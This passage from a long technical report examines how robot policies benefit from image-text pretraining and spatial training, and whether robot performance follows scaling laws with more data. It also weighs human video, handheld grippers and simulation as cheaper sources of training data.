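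*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, from the Toyota Research Institute, is the largest controlled study of this question. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies with the same 3-billion-parameter backbone and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. In the main comparisons, all the policies learned from the same 523 hours of robot demonstrations. Some also learned from other data, either in an earlier training phase, alongside the robot data, or both. This other data included 50 million samples of images with text, such as questions about where objects are.

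Training on images and text made the policies better at new tasks, at following reworded instructions and at coping with changes in lighting, texture and camera position. It made no statistically significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. RT-2 showed the same pattern in 2023, in far fewer comparisons. If image and text data improved movement directly, the policies would probably have improved on familiar tasks too, unless they were already doing them about as well as the demonstrations allowed.

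One result from Toyota does suggest better movement. The team trained a single model on all the useful kinds of data, then gave it 200 demonstrations of each of three new jobs, including packing a string bag and putting away clean dishes. Each job took about 13 steps, and the model completed 90.2 per cent of the work on average. Lin, Arora and colleagues report this as a 22.8 per cent improvement over a model trained only on Toyota's robot data. The weaker model failed mostly because it was imprecise. It couldn't get the cap onto a bottle, misaligned a spatula, or fumbled a transparent cup.

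However, the stronger model had also trained on 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots, so its better dexterity can't be attributed to text and images alone. The dexterity test did not include a version trained without those recordings, which would have helped separate the two effects.

These experiments support the modest case for VLAs. Pretraining on text and images helps a robot recognise objects, cope with unfamiliar scenes and follow instructions, and better vision probably makes some delicate movements more accurate. There is little evidence that the robot learns the movements themselves from this pretraining. In the DexJoCo tests, for example, the largest backbone did best on the three hardest two-handed tasks but succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the microwave task, compared with 89 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

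### Teaching the backbone about robots first

If a backbone's visual representations are too coarse for control, an obvious remedy is to train it on questions about space and robots before attaching an action head. Developers have produced large sets of such questions, in which the model must, for example, point at an object, estimate a distance, or choose which arrow shows where the robot will move next.

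Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried seven versions of this training, and each led to slightly worse policies on CALVIN. Training on one set of questions, drawn from 176,000 robot recordings, improved the model's score on the accompanying test by 60 per cent but lowered the average number of completed instructions from 3.86 to 3.76.

Lin, Huang and colleagues tested seven kinds of questions and got more mixed results. Nearly all helped on LIBERO's long tasks, by up to 4 points. They mostly hurt performance on SimplerEnv, by up to 8 points, and made little difference on RoboCasa. The best combination paired questions about where things are with questions about what the hand is doing, and adding more kinds made the results worse.

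How the training changes the backbone turned out to matter more than the choice of questions. Lin, Huang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter every weight, with a lighter method called LoRA. If *W* is one of the network's tables of weights, LoRA leaves *W* as it is and learns a correction made from two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

For a table with 2,560 rows and columns, *W* has about 6.6 million numbers. If *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, together they have about 330,000, or 5 per cent as many, which limits how far the model can move from what it had already learned. After training on questions about locating objects, the model scored 95.6 per cent on LIBERO's long tasks with the lighter method and 90.5 with full fine-tuning. With no extra training, it scored 92.4. Full fine-tuning taught the model the questions more thoroughly but made it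 a worse starting point for a robot. This fits the finding behind knowledge insulation that careless training on actions damages what the backbone learned in pretraining.

Robot recordings have helped more consistently than questions about robots. When Lin, Huang and colleagues trained the backbone on recordings from another humanoid, the RoboCasa score rose from 49.5 per cent to 52.0 with full fine-tuning and 54.0 with LoRA. Training on the two best kinds of questions before the recordings raised the score to 55.2.

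Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, got larger gains by designing the whole training stage around the backbone. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on open robot datasets mixed with image captions, and froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model to protect the model's existing knowledge. They also attached three different action heads at once, because a backbone trained with only one tended to arrange its features in a way the other heads couldn't use. After training, they kept only the backbone.

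With a new head and the same demonstrations, that backbone scored 82.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 75.0 for the original Qwen model. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, it scored 80.5 per cent against 61.7. On a humanoid that was absent from the robot datasets, it scored 49.5 per cent with a fifth of the demonstrations, while the original scored 48.8 with all of them.

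The gain on LIBERO-Plus came from tests that moved the camera, where success rose from 47.0 to 73.9 per cent, and tests that changed the robot's starting posture. On tests with reworded instructions, success fell from 87.0 to 81.5 per cent. Even with captions in the training mixture, the backbone seems to have become slightly worse at language in exchange for representing better where things are.

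Lin, Arora and colleagues found that policies got worse at new tasks when the backbone was trained on actions written as FAST tokens, which Driess and colleagues use in knowledge insulation. They suspect that such exact descriptions make the backbone memorise particular movements. Adding recordings from other robots reduced the harm, so the tokens may need far more robot data than Toyota used, and Physical Intelligence has much more.

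### What robots give back to general models

Training on robot data might also make models better at geometry, reading diagrams or understanding video, by teaching them how objects move and fit together. If so, AI companies would have a reason to collect robot data even if they never sold a robot.

"Embodied reasoning" models are the natural place to look for evidence. These are vision-language models adapted to answer physical questions in text. A robot's software might query one to find out whether the plate is on the stove yet, or where to grip it. The best known is Google's Gemini Robotics-ER. Google DeepMind built version 1.6 on Gemini 3.0 Flash (Google DeepMind, April 2026 model card) and version 2 on the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, July 2026 model card).

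Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the new version has the highest accuracy at judging from images or video whether a task has succeeded, answering questions about physical scenes, and reading ten types of instrument. This accuracy is useful for a robot that has to check its own work, but the results are weaker evidence about whether robotics training improves Gemini. The underlying general model also changed between versions, so some of the progress would have happened without any robotics training. The tests also consist of questions that robots need answered, where a specialised model ought to do well.

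NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 is also trained for physical reasoning, and *ScaleVLA* compares it with the general-purpose Qwen3-VL at two sizes. At 2 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL did better on LIBERO-PRO, while Cosmos-Reason2 did better on DexJoCo with varied object positions. At 32 billion, Cosmos-Reason2 did better on LIBERO-PRO, by 30.1 per cent to 22.8, and the two were nearly level on LIBERO. Training for physical reasoning gave no consistent advantage even for controlling robots, the use it should suit best.

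The other controlled studies mostly report losses. Lin, Huang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on questions about robots made the model lose a substantial part of its general ability. Lin, Arora and colleagues found that training on robot data alone weakened the backbone's understanding of images and language, and that adding the right kinds of other data preserved it.

All these experiments add robot data to a small model after its general training, when the new data is most likely to make the model lose other abilities. A company could instead mix robot recordings into the original pretraining data, as a small share of a very large collection. Testing whether that makes a better general model would take two full pretraining runs, one with the recordings and one without, and a comparison on tasks unrelated to robots.

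## Do robots improve predictably with more data and larger models?

Robot companies would like to forecast how much another hundred thousand hours of recordings would help before paying for them, as language model developers could do with scaling curves. Hardly anyone doubts that robots improve with more data. The dispute is over whether a formula fitted to today's results will still hold with ten or a hundred times the data, and whether it describes task completion or only something easier to measure.

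### What a power law costs

The usual formula is a power law. If *D* is the amount of data, then

error = *a* · *D*^(−*b*)

where *a* sets the overall level and the exponent *b* sets how quickly the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−*b*), so halving the error takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much data. That is 4 times as much if *b* is 0.5 and 32 times as much if *b* is 0.2.

Each halving of the failure rate multiplies the number of demonstrations needed. Suppose a robot fails to put the plate on the stove in half its attempts after 1,000 demonstrations. With an exponent of 0.5, it needs 4,000 demonstrations to bring failures down to 25 per cent and 16,000 to reach 12.5 per cent. With an exponent of 0.2, it needs 32,000 and then about a million.

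A power law is a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Extending that line beyond the data can be misleading, because some failures persist however much data of the same kind a laboratory collects, for instance when the gripper is too weak to hold the plate. Researchers account for these failures by adding a constant *E* to the formula, which gives the curve a floor, a value it can't fall below. Over a short range, curves with and without a floor can look the same.

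### What researchers knew before 2025

The early work dealt with small collections and single tasks. Lin and colleagues (2024), a different team from the two in the previous section, studied how well single-task policies handled unfamiliar objects and places. Sartor and Thompson (2024) report in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* that performance in Lin's study roughly followed a power law in the number of different objects and environments, with exponents between 0.446 and 0.844. Halving the error would therefore take two to five times as many objects or places. Variety mattered more than the number of demonstrations, so someone teaching the plate task would do better to record a few attempts in each of many kitchens than hundreds in one.

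Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers on foundation models in robotics. Only 13 per cent contained any test of scale, and most of those varied the amount of data. They fitted a separate power law, with a floor, to the failure rates in each test. The table gives their average exponents for data, and how much data each would require if there were no floor.

| Tests | Average exponent | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures to a tenth |
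|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 0.389 | 6 times | 370 times |
| All tests | 0.276 | 12 times | 4,200 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.155 | 88 times | 2.8 million times |

The best results from each test averaged 67 per cent success. Raising that to 99 per cent would mean cutting failures from 33 in a hundred to one, which would take about 300,000 times as much data at the overall average exponent. Unfamiliar tasks, which are the reason for building a general-purpose robot, would require far more data still.

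These exponents are rough. In the median test, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest, and many tests had just three data points. A formula with three adjustable numbers can often pass through three points exactly, while the straight lines that fitted worse had only two, so the good fit that Sartor and Thompson report is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis also concentrated on exponents between 0 and 1, which left out 13 per cent of the tests, including any in which more data made the robot worse.

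Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models, for which Kaplan and colleagues found exponents between 0.05 and 0.1. However, the robot exponents describe failed tasks rather than errors in predicting text. Cutting prediction error by 5 per cent can make a language model noticeably better, but the same cut in a robot's failures, from 20 in a hundred tasks to 19, hardly improves the robot.

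### GEN-0

From November 2025, developers with far more data ran experiments of their own. The table shows what each one changed and measured.

| System | What changed | Range | What the developer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, from Generalist | Data and model size | Parts of a collection of 270,000 hours; 1 to 7 billion parameters | Mostly prediction error, with some robot trials |
| LingBot-VLA, from Robbyant | Data | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Success and partial progress |
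| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Data and model size | 2,500 to 20,000 hours; 2 to 10 billion parameters | Prediction error and success |
| Humanoid-GPT, from Galbot | Data and type of network | 2 million to 2 billion frames | Success at copying movements |
| Cortex, from Embo | Computing power | 400-fold | Average success |

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* comes closest to the methods of language research. The company pretrained copies of its model on different amounts of data, then trained all of them further on the same 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. It compared the movements each copy predicted with those in recordings it had set aside. More pretraining lowered the prediction error on all 16, and the company fitted the results with

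*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^α

This is the same power law, with *L* as the error, α in place of *b*, and *D*_c^α in place of *a*. Generalist uses it to estimate how much data a customer's job would need. For one job, which includes unscrambling, buttoning and hanging clothes, the company has extended the curve to a billion recorded movement sequences.

The company also tested real robots, using evaluators who didn't know which version of the model they were judging. With only 5.6 hours of recordings for the tasks, success rose with the amount of pretraining. The best results, up to 99 per cent, came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task recordings. Different people had collected the pretraining data and the task recordings in different places, so the gains didn't come simply from the same rooms appearing in both.

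Model size mattered too. The versions with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist AI calls this a "phase transition" and links it to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which are easy for people, are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. If model size has such a threshold, a lab that tests only small models could wrongly conclude that more data doesn't help.

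But three sizes are too few to show that the change is sudden. The model's ability to absorb data may improve gradually across the wide gap between 1 and 6 billion parameters. The comparison also uses prediction error on a single withheld task, so it doesn't show whether a robot running the larger model would suddenly be able to do jobs that the smaller one could not.

### Counting completed tasks

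Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, measured how robots' task performance changed with more pretraining data. They pretrained their model, LingBot-VLA, on increasing amounts of data recorded from nine kinds of teleoperated two-armed robot, then tested each version on 25 tasks with three kinds of robot. Success and partial progress both kept rising up to 20,000 hours of data, and the trend was broadly the same for each kind of robot.

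The model improved as its developer added data, but the final version was still far from useful. On the full set of 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations per task on each robot, it succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time and completed 35 per cent of the work on average. π0.5 succeeded 13 per cent of the time. The tasks were deliberately varied, and about half the basic actions in them were not among the 100 most common in the pretraining data.

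They also show that some hours of data are more useful than others. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, one of the models used for comparison, succeeded in 14 per cent of trials on one kind of robot and in 3 to 7 per cent on the other three. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of data from that robot in GR00T's pretraining. A curve based only on hours of data doesn't account for which robot the data came from.

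Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, collected over 100,000 hours of recordings with handheld grippers, but its scaling tests stopped at about 20,000 hours because of a limited computing budget (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). The team pretrained versions of a 5-billion-parameter VLA on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the 20,000 hours, then trained each version on the same robot recordings. They tested the robots in unfamiliar rooms on putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.

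Without any pretraining on movement, the robots succeeded 26 per cent of the time. An eighth of the data raised this to 53 per cent, half of it to 69 and all of it to 75. These figures are enough for a rough test of the power law. Failures fell from 47 to 31 per cent as the data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 hours, so

*b* = ln(47/31) / ln(10,000/2,500) ≈ 0.30

With that exponent, doubling the data again should reduce failures to 31 × 2^(−0.30) ≈ 25 per cent, which is what the robots achieved.

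The agreement is encouraging, but it covers one doubling on four tasks and may be partly luck. The success rates for shoes with the three model sizes, 58, 75 and 92 per cent, match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. With 12 attempts, one more failure lowers the success rate by eight percentage points.

Extending the same curve to 99 per cent success gives about 900 million hours of recordings, or roughly 100,000 years, which happens to match the length of Goldberg's "data gap". No company would collect that much, because a robot needs far less data when the recordings are of the task it has to do. When Xiaomi gave its finished model an average of less than 10 hours of recordings for each of four new tasks, the model succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the company's page about the model, reports 85 per cent with four times as much data. But success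 on one of the four tasks, refilling a printer, fell from 70 per cent to 60, a difference of one attempt in ten.

Larger models also did better. With all 20,000 hours of training data, success in the unfamiliar rooms was 61 per cent for the smallest model, 75 for the middle one and 79 for the largest. Most researchers have found a less clear gain from enlarging the pretrained backbone alone. Xiaomi enlarged both the backbone and the action head, and had much more movement data. The result fits Generalist's idea that large models help only when there is enough data, although Xiaomi's smallest model, with 2.6 billion parameters, was already useful.

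The company's page describes the rise in success as steady and predictable. The paper more cautiously notes that the gains shrink as the data grows. These descriptions can both be true, because a power law predicts shrinking gains.

### Copying human movements

The widest range of data comes from a different problem, motion tracking. A humanoid receives a target movement, such as a recorded dance, and its policy has to move the joints so that the body follows it without falling. Motion-capture studios have recorded people for decades, so data is plentiful, and the robot doesn't have to handle objects.

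Galbot trained its Humanoid-GPT on 2 billion frames of motion capture. Like a language model, the network predicts movements from what came before. *超越SONIC！人形机器人“小脑”的GPT时刻来了，还有史上最大动捕数据，整整20亿帧* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Humanoid-GPT could follow 92.58 per cent of test movements that were not in its training data, compared with 76.89 per cent for an older, simpler type of network trained on 2 million frames.

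Failures therefore fell to about a third, but the larger system had both a thousand times more data and a better network. If the data deserved all the credit, the exponent would be

ln(23.11/7.42) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.16

The true figure for data is probably lower, because the type of network also affects the result. Machine Heart's *Beyond SONIC*, an English digest, reports 81.48 per cent for another older design. The test movements came from AMASS, a public collection that also supplied some of the training data, so they may closely resemble the training movements.

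Galbot presents this as the world's first proven scaling law for motion control. NVIDIA makes a similar claim for SONIC. Luo, Yuan and colleagues report in *Science Robotics* that increasing model size, data and computing power together produced a humanoid controller with natural and robust movements. Because two groups reached the same conclusion, it is more credible that motion tracking improves with scale. But their results are weak evidence about tasks like handling plates or using a stove, because a robot that can follow a recorded reach perfectly still has to work out where to reach and how hard to grip.

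### When prediction error and success disagree

Jianlan Luo, chief scientist of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, thinks roboticists have borrowed the wrong measure from language research. In an interview in Cheng's *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, he argues that a falling error on stored recordings shows only that a model fits those recordings better. A language model's pretraining error has a fairly stable relationship with what the model can do, but a robot has to deal with contact, disturbances, differences in hardware and the results of its own mistakes, which stored recordings cannot test.

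The plate example shows how the two measures can come apart. Of the 400 commands in an attempt, perhaps ten decide whether the gripper closes properly on the rim. Suppose a new policy halves the squared error on the other 390 commands but doubles it on those ten. Compared with the old average, the new one is

(390 × 0.5 + 10 × 2) / 400 ≈ 0.54

The error has fallen by almost half, and the robot has become worse at picking up the plate.

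In long tasks, small improvements at each step can add up to a large gain in overall success. If a job has 20 steps and one slip ruins it, a robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes 36 per cent of its attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it finishes 67 per cent. Xiaomi's comparison of model sizes may be an example. Prediction error varied less across the three sizes than across models trained on different amounts of data, but success still rose by 18 points from the smallest model to the largest.

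Squared error also punishes a policy for making a different good choice, such as passing the glass on the right when the person in the recording passed it on the left. Generalist AI therefore uses a further measure, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*q*‖*p*) = average of [log *q*(*a*) − log *p*(*a*)] over actions *a* drawn from *q*

*q* is the range of movements the policy might make, and *p* is the range that people made. In principle, the measure penalises movements that nobody would make, such as hitting the glass, but doesn't penalise a policy for always going to the right. The company has only one recording of each moment, so it has to approximate *p*, and a good alternative to the recorded movement can still be penalised.

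The two measures, prediction error and divergence, rank pretraining data differently. Generalist compared eight pretraining sets on three groups of tasks. One set had the highest prediction error in two groups and the lowest divergence in two. The company suggests that a model with this combination keeps more alternatives open, which may help in later reinforcement learning. It also concludes that the quality and variety of data matter more than volume, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues (2024).

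Luo is right about the limits of prediction error as evidence, but the robot trials weaken the broader case against scaling. At Generalist and Xiaomi, more pretraining lowered the error and raised success on real robots, including in Xiaomi's trials in rooms that were not in the training data. The two measures evidently tend to improve together when a laboratory adds a lot of varied data. Small differences in error, however, don't reliably predict differences in success. In the charger trials in the previous section, two policies had almost identical errors but very different success rates.

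Even success rates can mislead if they are averages. In November 2026 Embo, a start-up, measured the average success of its Cortex model over a 400-fold range of computing power. Success varied widely by skill, with 93 per cent on one dishwasher skill and 24 per cent on another. The average of those two is 58.5 per cent, but a job that needed both would succeed only about 22 per cent of the time if the failures were independent. A customer can't use a smooth average to predict when a particular skill will become good enough.

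Embo (2026) acknowledges that today's robot skills often fail with new objects or situations. It still proposes more scale, through pretraining on internet video followed by practice in situations that the model generates.

### Whether robotics is on the same path as language

Some researchers expect robotics to repeat the history of language models almost step by step. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts large-scale pretraining by imitation, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. He argues that scaling worked so well for text because, once developers had removed duplicates, nearly every new web page contained something the model hadn't seen, even if it was only a new kind of typing error.

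This explanation helps because it gives a condition that robot data may or may not meet. Recordings from a thousand different kitchens would meet it, but a thousand recordings of the same weld would not. The *D* in the power law has to stand for something like varied experience, which robotics has no accepted way to measure. Luo complains that companies that boast of millions of data points may be counting videos, simulated attempts or repetitions of one task. Language researchers all count tokens, so one laboratory's curve is roughly comparable with another's, even if some text is more useful than the rest.

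The robot curves also cover a much narrower range than the language ones, some of which span more than seven orders of magnitude. The LingBot-VLA tests cover a seven-fold range of data and the Xiaomi tests an eight-fold range, both less than one order of magnitude. Xiaomi's few data points could roughly fit a power law, a logarithm or a curve that is about to flatten. A company that reports "no signs of saturation" over such a range has shown little more than that performance does not plateau early.

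Correctly forecasting the result of a larger training run would be more convincing than extending the curve. Generalist has made a forecast for the clothes task, but its GEN-0 page doesn't report a check against a larger run. The forecast is also only for prediction error, so even if it is correct, the company will still have to measure how many shirts the robot gets onto hangers.

The company's next model can't serve as the check. The Robot Report says that GEN-1, announced five months after GEN-0, averaged 99 per cent on tasks where earlier models had reached 64. Over those months, Generalist's collection grew from 270,000 hours to about half a million. If the earlier models had learned from the full 270,000 hours, the extra data could explain the improvement only with an exponent of

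ln(36/1) / ln(500/270) ≈ 5.8

which is about seven times the highest that Lin and colleagues found. Something else must have done most of the work, and Generalist AI says it had completely redesigned the model. For customers this is good news, because robots improved much faster than a scaling curve would have suggested. But it also means that a curve fitted to one design may be a poor guide to the next, and that robotics may progress by jumps in method as much as by steady growth in data.

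Luo proposes measuring a different curve, the amount of new data a robot needs at each new workplace. A company might have to collect a lot in its first 20 convenience stores, but if the approach works, it should need almost none by the hundredth. This has the advantage of measuring something a customer pays for. Luo also thinks data from 10,000 homes might be enough for a robot to work in 100 million, though he says nobody can prove it yet.

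Xiaomi could run a simpler check, since it has already trained a model on all 100,000 hours. If the exponent of 0.30 holds, the 5-billion-parameter version should fail about 15 per cent of the time on the same four household tasks, provided the later training on robot recordings stays the same. A success rate near 85 per cent over a few hundred attempts would be the best evidence so far that task failure rates follow a power law. If the success rate stayed at about 75 per cent, the curve would already have flattened.

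## Can human video, simulation and language models supply the missing data?

Xiaomi could collect 100,000 hours of recordings because people made them with handheld grippers and needed no robot. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, a page from the venture capital firm Wing, puts the cost of teleoperation at more than $100 an hour. At that price, Xiaomi's collection would have cost over $10 million. The cheaper substitutes are recordings of people, simulation, and material generated by other models. A policy can imitate this data only if something in the data can stand in for the robot's actions, and every conversion loses some information.

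### Handheld grippers

The best-known handheld gripper is UMI, which researchers at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute introduced in 2024. It is 3D-printed and has two fingers, a trigger and a wide-angle camera. Someone uses the gripper to pick up the plate and put it on the stove. Software works out the camera's path from its motion sensors and from how fixed points in the room shift between frames, and it uses markers on the fingers to measure how far apart they are. This gives the usual seven numbers for each moment.

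Coordinates in one person's kitchen mean nothing to a robot in another, so the policy learns relative movements. If *T*ₜ is the gripper's position and orientation at time *t*, written as a matrix, the action *k* steps ahead is

*T*ₜ⁻¹ *T*ₜ₊ₖ

which is the later pose as seen from the present one. "Two centimetres forward and slightly down" works in any kitchen. The robot carries the same fingers and the same camera, so its images look much like those in the recordings. In one UMI experiment, people recorded 1,400 demonstrations of putting a cup on a saucer in 30 places, and the policy then succeeded about 70 per cent of the time in new places.

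The recordings contain no joint angles, and a person can reach places the robot's arm can't, so the software has to discard those attempts. A basic UMI doesn't record force either, but the person holding it can feel the plate, which still improves the data for the reasons Generalist gives against teleoperation. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, points out that teleoperators also have to translate their movements into a distant workspace.

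Tracking errors are another drawback of human demonstrations. *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) reduces them by giving the gripper a distinctive colour, so that software can separate it from the background and fit its known shape to the image. In simulation, policies trained only on these recordings reached 88.1 per cent of the performance of policies trained on robot demonstrations. The gap of about 12 per cent roughly measures how much performance is lost in the change from human to robot body when the tracking is good.

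### From a filmed hand to a robot action

A camera on someone's head is cheaper still, and it leaves both hands free. In August 2026 Figure AI opened Index, a platform that pays people to film their daily tasks. According to 机器之心, users in 108 countries had uploaded over 16 million videos in four months for $15 million, or a little under a dollar each. Users were adding 4.9 years of video a day. At that rate, the platform would take about 56 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years.

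Video of a hand contains no robot actions, so software has to construct them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe the conversion in detail for 50,000 hours of first-person video:

1. Hand-tracking software estimates the position and orientation of each wrist in every frame.
2. Because the head moves, the software re-expresses the wrist's pose relative to the camera. If *C* is the camera's pose in the room and *H* is the wrist's, the result is *C*⁻¹*H*.
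3. Datasets attach different axes to the wrist, so the software rotates them until the first axis always points at the knuckle of the middle finger.
4. The distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger becomes the opening of the gripper:

*g* = (*d* − *d*_closed) / (*d*_open − *d*_closed)

The software limits *g* to values between 0 and 1. If a hand's gap measures 2 centimetres when closed and 10 when open, a gap of 4 centimetres gives *g* = 0.25. Each hand has three numbers for position, four for orientation and one for opening, so an action for two hands consists of 16 numbers.

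The team started with about 104,000 hours of video and discarded more than half, including clips in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or people did little. Aligning the coordinates also helped. In a test with 1,000 hours of video, a simulated robot succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time against new backgrounds when the coordinates matched, and 43.2 per cent when each dataset kept its own coordinates.

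This conversion loses three of the five fingers and information about force. The RAI Institute adds that a hand often hides the small object it is holding. Zhai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating What Works*, find that human video is a good guide to what a robot should do after it has grasped an object, but a poorer guide to grasping, especially when the robot's hand isn't like a person's, so they use simulation to filter the human data.

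Even so, the estimated hand movements help a lot. Ma, Li and colleagues trained one model to predict only the video, and another to also predict hand movements for about half of it. After the same amount of training, simulated robots working against new backgrounds succeeded 13.0 per cent of the time with the first model and 34.8 per cent with the second. Ordinary web video without usable hand tracking would presumably help much less.

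### Human video against robot data

In *HumanScale*, an earlier study from the same group, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared human video with robot recordings by pretraining the same world action model on 5,000 hours of one or the other. They then trained both versions on 1,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks with a two-armed robot, and measured the error in predicted actions on recordings set aside for testing.

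On those 15 tasks, the errors were close, at 0.0067 after human video and 0.0071 after robot data. On 25 tasks that neither model had trained on, the error was about 20 per cent lower after human video, at 0.0204 compared with 0.0254 after robot data. More human video kept lowering the error on the new tasks, while more robot data hardly helped.

The study's headline figures come from comparisons with a model that had neither kind of pretraining. They are a 24 per cent lower error and, on a real robot, success rates of 92.5 per cent with familiar objects and 90 per cent with new ones. The team did not test the robot-pretrained model on the real robot, and, as the previous section explained, a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform better.

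*Open-HumanWAM* provides part of the missing test in a simulator. Ma, Li and colleagues gave each pretrained model 50 demonstrations of each of 50 two-armed tasks, all recorded in tidy scenes, and counted completed tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Pretraining | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height |
|---|---|---|
| Human video, 1,000 hours | 48.2 | 25.9 |
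| Human video, 5,000 hours | 52.3 | 27.6 |
| Robot data, 5,000 hours | 45.6 | 22.4 |

A thousand hours of human video did better than five thousand hours of robot data. But with only 100 hours of each, robot data was slightly ahead in both columns.

These results reflect the variety of the data more than the difference between human and robot bodies. In a 100-hour sample from *HumanScale*, the human video contained about 45,000 recordings and the robot data about 8,000, because teleoperated arms move slowly and often pause. The robot data also came from a limited set of laboratories. Robot recordings from thousands of homes might do much better, and LingBot-VLA, which trained on teleoperation alone, kept improving up to 20,000 hours of data. The simulated comparison also used only the head camera for both kinds of data, which excluded the close-up views from the robots' wrists.

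For a company with a fixed budget, human video can be a better purchase than robot data, even if an equally varied hour of robot data would be more useful for training. An hour of human video costs less and usually shows more places.

### What improves with more human video

Ma, Li and colleagues increased the human video from 100 to 50,000 hours and fitted a straight line to the success rate *S* against the logarithm of the hours *H*:

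*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *H*

With the better of the two designs, success in the tidy scenes stayed between 87 and 89 per cent, about the same as without human video. Success rose from 49.1 to 73.2 per cent against new backgrounds, and from 21.5 to 42.9 per cent with everything changed. Text and images also help a robot more in unfamiliar settings than in familiar ones.

In the hardest setting, each tenfold increase in video raises success by about 8 points. If that trend held, reaching 90 per cent would take nearly a million times more video, so companies will need something besides more hours. More varied video may help, since among small collections of equal length, those covering more tasks and places gave better results overall. Recordings from robots may also help. On 20 real-world tasks with no demonstrations, a model trained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded 20.0 per cent of the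 time, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5 per cent.

Human video can also reduce the number of demonstrations a new robot needs. Against new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better after five demonstrations per task than a model trained without human video did after fifty. On a real two-armed robot, with 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, training on the full 50,000 hours raised the success rate from 57.5 to 87.5 per cent in the usual conditions. After the team changed the tablecloth or the lighting, the success rate was 67.5 per cent with human video and 2.5 per cent without it, in 40 trials each.

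Those robots had simple grippers. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, looked at robots with fingers, and compared a VLA with a WAM. They kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and trained each model with 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 per cent of some 1,850 hours of human video. The models predicted the pose of each wrist and all ten fingertips. From the smallest amount of video to the largest, the results changed as follows:

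| Measure | VLA | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot recordings | 20.2 per cent lower | 18.8 per cent lower |
| Error in wrist position, simulated kitchens | 14.6 per cent lower | 9.6 per cent lower |
| Success in simulated kitchens | 38.3 to 43.8 per cent | 39.6 to 45.4 per cent |

*EgoStudy* concludes that VLAs gain more from additional human video, while WAMs do better when there is little of it. The prediction errors support this, but the success rates don't, since the WAM stayed ahead of the VLA and gained slightly more from the added video. Each success rate comes from 240 trials, with a standard error of about 3 points, so even the gains could be due to chance.

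More human video improved predictions of where the wrist should go, but did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist should turn or what the fingertips should do. Yuan and colleagues suspect that small errors in hand tracking hide these finer movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. Human video may therefore help least with the many-fingered hands that Brooks doubts, even though they look the most like human hands.

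### Multiplying demonstrations in simulation

A simulator records every position and action exactly, but someone still has to show the virtual robot what to do. MimicGen, which NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin released in 2023, generates many demonstrations from a few. It divides a person's demonstration into segments, each tied to one object. For example, the segment for grasping a plate is tied to the plate, and the segment for setting it down on the stove is tied to the stove.

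Suppose the plate had pose *P* in the original recording and has pose *P*′ in a new scene. If the gripper's pose at some moment was *G*, the software calculates

*G*′ = *P*′ *P*⁻¹ *G*

so that the gripper stands in the same relation to the plate as before. If the plate has moved 30 centimetres to the left and turned by 90 degrees, the whole approach moves and turns with it. The software joins the segments with straight movements, plays the result in the simulator, and keeps it only if the task succeeds. From about 200 human demonstrations, MimicGen produced more than 50,000 across 18 tasks.

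The new demonstrations vary the layout, but they contain only the grasps people showed in the original 200. They also teach the robot about a simulated plate. *CyberDemo* (2024) noted that researchers could make a dataset hundreds of times larger this way, but had mostly tested the resulting policies in the same simulator.

Simulation differs from reality both visually and physically. The virtual stove may be too clean, and the virtual plate may slide too easily. Researchers often address both problems by randomising the lighting, textures, weights and friction in each simulated attempt, hoping that the real kitchen will fall within the range. This doesn't fully answer Goldberg's objection about handling objects, because the simulator's equations for a towel or a plastic bag may be wrong in ways that no choice of friction corrects.

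Another approach is to copy the real scene in simulation. World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional spaces, acquired the simulation start-up SceniX in July 2026. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning one physical task into many controllable simulated versions, for training and for finding failures before they happen on hardware. Vedder thinks reinforcement learning in such copies is the main research left in robotics.

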